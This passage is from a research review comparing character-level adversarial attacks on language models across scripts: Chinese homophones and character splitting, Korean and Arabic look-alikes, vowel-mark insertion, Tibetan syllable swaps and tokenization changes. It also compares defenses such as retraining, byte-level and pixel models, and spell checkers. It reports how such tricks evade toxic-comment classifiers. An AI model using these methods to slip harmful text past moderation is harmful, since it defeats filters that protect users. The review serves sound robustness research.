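Even this comparison isn't fully controlled, because the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text, depending on how finely a tokenizer divides each language. The "keyboard errors" also differed, since a Chinese one was a whole wrong character, chosen for its pronunciation or position in the typing software, while an Italian one was a wrong letter.

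Tokenization can cause problems even when the text is unchanged. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three language models on six tasks in 27 languages, giving them the same text with unusual token boundaries. In English, this would be like receiving "un" and "happy" instead of "unhappy".

Random boundaries lowered the average score by 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Sequences with random boundaries were longer than the normal ones, which could explain some of the loss, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tested sequences at most 5% longer than normal. The table shows accuracy on science questions for some of the languages.

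| Language | Script | Normal boundaries | Altered boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | Latin | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Hungarian | Latin | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Croatian | Latin | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Performance fell in Hungarian despite its Latin script, but barely fell in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues had also found only small losses when they split Chinese into single characters. Across languages, the losses tended to be larger where the tokenizer normally splits words into more pieces.

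Croatian and Serbian come closest to a natural experiment on the effect of script. Their standard forms are so similar that speakers understand each other easily, but the test used Latin letters for Croatian and Cyrillic for Serbian. The model's initial accuracy was almost the same in both languages, and it fell by about three points in each. This is evidence against a large effect of script by itself, though it comes from one pair of languages and one kind of change.

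A model can also lose little because it was already weak. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main comparison, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Qwen's vocabulary allows only about ten ways to divide a typical Gujarati sentence, while Gemma's allows about 10⁶⁰. When token boundaries were altered in Gujarati, Qwen lost 1.7 points and Gemma lost 4.2, but Qwen had few whole-word tokens to lose and scored lower before the change.

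None of these studies fully separates the effect of script from the effect of the amount of training data. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge this and add that vocabulary and pretraining could matter too. A better experiment would train models on the same text in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters, and apply matching errors to both. The models tested in these studies are also all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, where the gaps between languages may be narrower.

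### Retraining on altered text

Training on attacked examples is the easiest defense to move between languages, because it needs only an attack that works in the new language. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 training reviews, then trained their Chinese classifier further on the texts that had fooled it. This lowered the combined attack's success rate from 87.5% to 60.3%.

The English experiments included a stricter test that the developers of the Chinese encoders RoCBert and RoChBert did not run. Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on every kind of change except the one in the test. On natural language inference, this recovered about 10 percentage points of accuracy on average, half as much as training on the same kind of change. The gain varied, however. At the highest attack level, accuracy rose from 35% to 61% on text with inserted symbols, but only from 34% to 40% on text with look-alike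 characters.

Training in one language can also improve results in others. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen on English science questions, using up to thirty copies of each question with different token boundaries. In their best version, average accuracy across all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal boundaries and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative loss from random boundaries barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so the model mostly became better at the task, although Ghosh and Jyothi call this an improvement in robustness. Training on thirty copies with normal boundaries raised accuracy almost as much, to 81.2% and 73.7%.

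### Reading bytes

A model that reads bytes has no word tokens for an attacker to break. TokSuite's byte-level model uses the tokenizer from Google's ByT5. The table compares the byte-level model's relative loss of accuracy with the average for all fourteen models. A negative number again means that accuracy improved.

| Change | Chinese, bytes | Chinese, average | Farsi, bytes | Farsi, average |
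|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | 11% | 19% | 26% | 26% |
| Latin letters | 46% | 60% | 61% | 55% |
| Invisible characters | −11% | −1% | 32% | 24% |

Byte-level tokenization helped in Chinese, where it also reduced the average loss caused by scanning errors from 24% to 11%. It didn't help in Farsi, where keyboard errors were just as harmful as with other tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that bytes help because an error changes their sequence in a predictable way, but that doesn't explain the Farsi result.

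The Chinese test had only about 27 questions for each kind of change, so the eight-point difference for keyboard errors amounts to about two questions. The byte model's advantage is more convincing because it recurs across several kinds of change. But the model needs an average of 5.0 tokens per Chinese word, compared with about 1.2 for the most compact tokenizers, so it processes much longer sequences.

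### Reading pictures

Another option is to give the model pictures of words. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) drew each token as an image 50 pixels wide and 20 high, then used a layer of weights to turn it into a vector. The rest was an ordinary small language model that predicts the next token. They trained this model and a normal text model on the same English books and Wikipedia articles.

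They measured how well the models predicted text with perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Lower is better. A model that guessed evenly among the 32,001 entries in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,001.

| Language | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 495 | 279 |
| German | 28,857 | 22,387 |
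| Russian | 1,302,480 | 298,420 |
| Chinese | 424,341 | 7,606 |
| Japanese | 503,817 | 5,578 |
| Hindi | 228,299 | 6,920 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the pixel model is much more resilient than the text model in non-Latin scripts. Relative to English, the pixel model's perplexity rose 27-fold in Chinese, while the text model's rose 856-fold. In German, however, the pixel model's perplexity rose 80-fold and the text model's rose 58-fold.

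But neither model had learned any of these languages. In Chinese, the text model did worse than uniform guessing because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens. The pixel model did better than uniform guessing, but its perplexity of 7,606 is still far too high for useful prediction. The table measures how badly an English model fails on an unfamiliar script, so it isn't evidence of how well a Chinese model withstands an attack.

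The team tested altered characters only in English, where the pixel model had a very large advantage over the text model. When a program replaced half of the characters, the text model's perplexity rose from 269 to 79,457, while the pixel model's rose from 139 to 485. Pictures might help equally with look-alikes in other scripts, but they can't show that 李 and 理 sound the same, and in SinoGlyphBench they made split characters harder to read.

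### Why a spell checker needs misspellings

A basic English spell checker looks up each word in a list and, if the word is missing, suggests listed words that differ by only a few letters. For "attaks", it can suggest "attacks", which has one more letter. Eger and Benz expected that a correction step could fix many of the errors in their tests. This is plausible because most of their changes produce non-words.

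A spell checker that relies on a word list misses attacks that produce a real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced "week" with "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly. Both words would be on any such list, so only the context reveals the mistake.

In other scripts, character-level edits often produce valid text even when the attacker doesn't aim for it. Chinese homophones are real characters, a Korean block usually stays valid without its final consonant, lengthening a vowel can turn one Hindi word into another, and the Tibetan attacks use existing syllables.

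The Arabic look-alike attack by Alshemali and Kalita is an exception because it avoids changes that produce dictionary words. A spell checker with the same dictionaries would therefore flag every altered word, but it would also flag names and dialect words and might not choose the right correction.

A corrector that uses context can catch some real-word errors, but it must also be designed to handle deliberate disguises. In the TextShield tests, a translator trained on disguised comments protected the classifier far better than two ordinary correctors did.

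### The cases side by side

The table gives one or two results for each script. "Normalization" here includes simple script-specific rules as well as the Unicode standard forms.

| Script and attack | Unit changed | Supply of substitutes | Does normalization undo it? | Evidence from readers | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, look-alikes | Letter | 20 per letter | Only for some decorative letters | None in the same study | Inference accuracy 90% → 34% |
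| Chinese, homophones | Character | About 8 common characters per toneless syllable | No | At least half the hidden keywords recovered in 60% of readings | Toxic comments caught 86% → 51% (CNTP) |
| Chinese, splitting | Component | Usually one split, if the layout allows it | No | 99% of single characters recovered | Toxic comments caught 86% → 69% (CNTP) |
| Chinese, Argot | Character or word | Five kinds of change | No | 84% found texts readable, with the original in view | Success rate 94% to 99.7% on small networks |
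| Korean, KOTOX | Letter, block or symbol | 65 blocks one letter away, plus other scripts | Only for some loose letters | Restored text scored 82 out of 100 (chrF) | XLM-R's F1 95 → 54 |
| Arabic, vowel marks | Optional mark | Nine common marks | Yes, with an Arabic rule | No reading test | AraBERT's accuracy 94% → 2% |
| Arabic, look-alikes | Letter | Often two to four with the same base shape | No | Change noticed in 52% of reviews; understanding not tested | BERT's accuracy 90% → 68% with one letter changed |
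| Hindi, sound | Vowel sign or consonant | 2.7 per word on average | No | Label correct for 90% of sentences, by listening | IndicBERTv2's accuracy 94% → 28%, averaged over Indic languages |
| Tibetan, TSCheater | Syllable | Similar-looking syllables from a list of 18,833 | No | At most 23% of successful texts accepted | Accuracy on news titles down 47 points |

The last column doesn't show which scripts are more vulnerable, because the attacks chose their changes in very different ways. Argot, TSCheater and the Indic attack searched for changes that fooled a particular model. CNTP and KOTOX applied fixed rules, and the English program chose words at random. Both methods normally do less damage than a search.

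The scores also measure different things. The falls in accuracy convert to success rates of about 98% for the Arabic vowel marks, 71% for the Indic sound changes and 25% for the Arabic look-alikes. But the first two attacks targeted tasks with two labels and could change many words, while the third changed one letter in a news article of about 275 words, and the model chose among seven topics. A fall in F1 can't be converted into a success rate, because F1 depends on which errors the model makes and how common each label is.

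Both attacks brought scores close to the level of guessing. The English model scored 34% on a task with three labels, and XLM-R scored 54 on a Korean task with two. Guessing scores lower with three labels, so the English score had more room to fall. Its larger drop, 56 points against 41, doesn't mean that the English attack was stronger.

A limit on the perturbation rate, the share of characters an attack may change, allows very different amounts of damage in different scripts, even when it is set at 10% for all of them. The Korean word 한국 (Hanguk, "Korea") has two blocks and six letters. Changing one letter alters 50% of the characters if the computer stores whole blocks, but 17% if it stores separate letters. Replacing one Chinese character can replace a whole word, while adding an Arabic vowel mark leaves every letter intact.

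The reading tests also lack a common standard. Argot's volunteers and the Tibetan annotators saw the original text, while the Weibo and KOTOX readers had to recover the original from the altered text. The Hindi speakers listened to the sound-based changes, and SinoGlyphBench's annotators decoded single characters.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. CNTP applied homophones and splits to the toxic words in comments from the same source and tested the same nine models on both, so its results are good evidence that homophones were harder for those models to detect than splits. Even within one study, though, one kind of change can have more substitutes to choose from than another, as in the Indic study.
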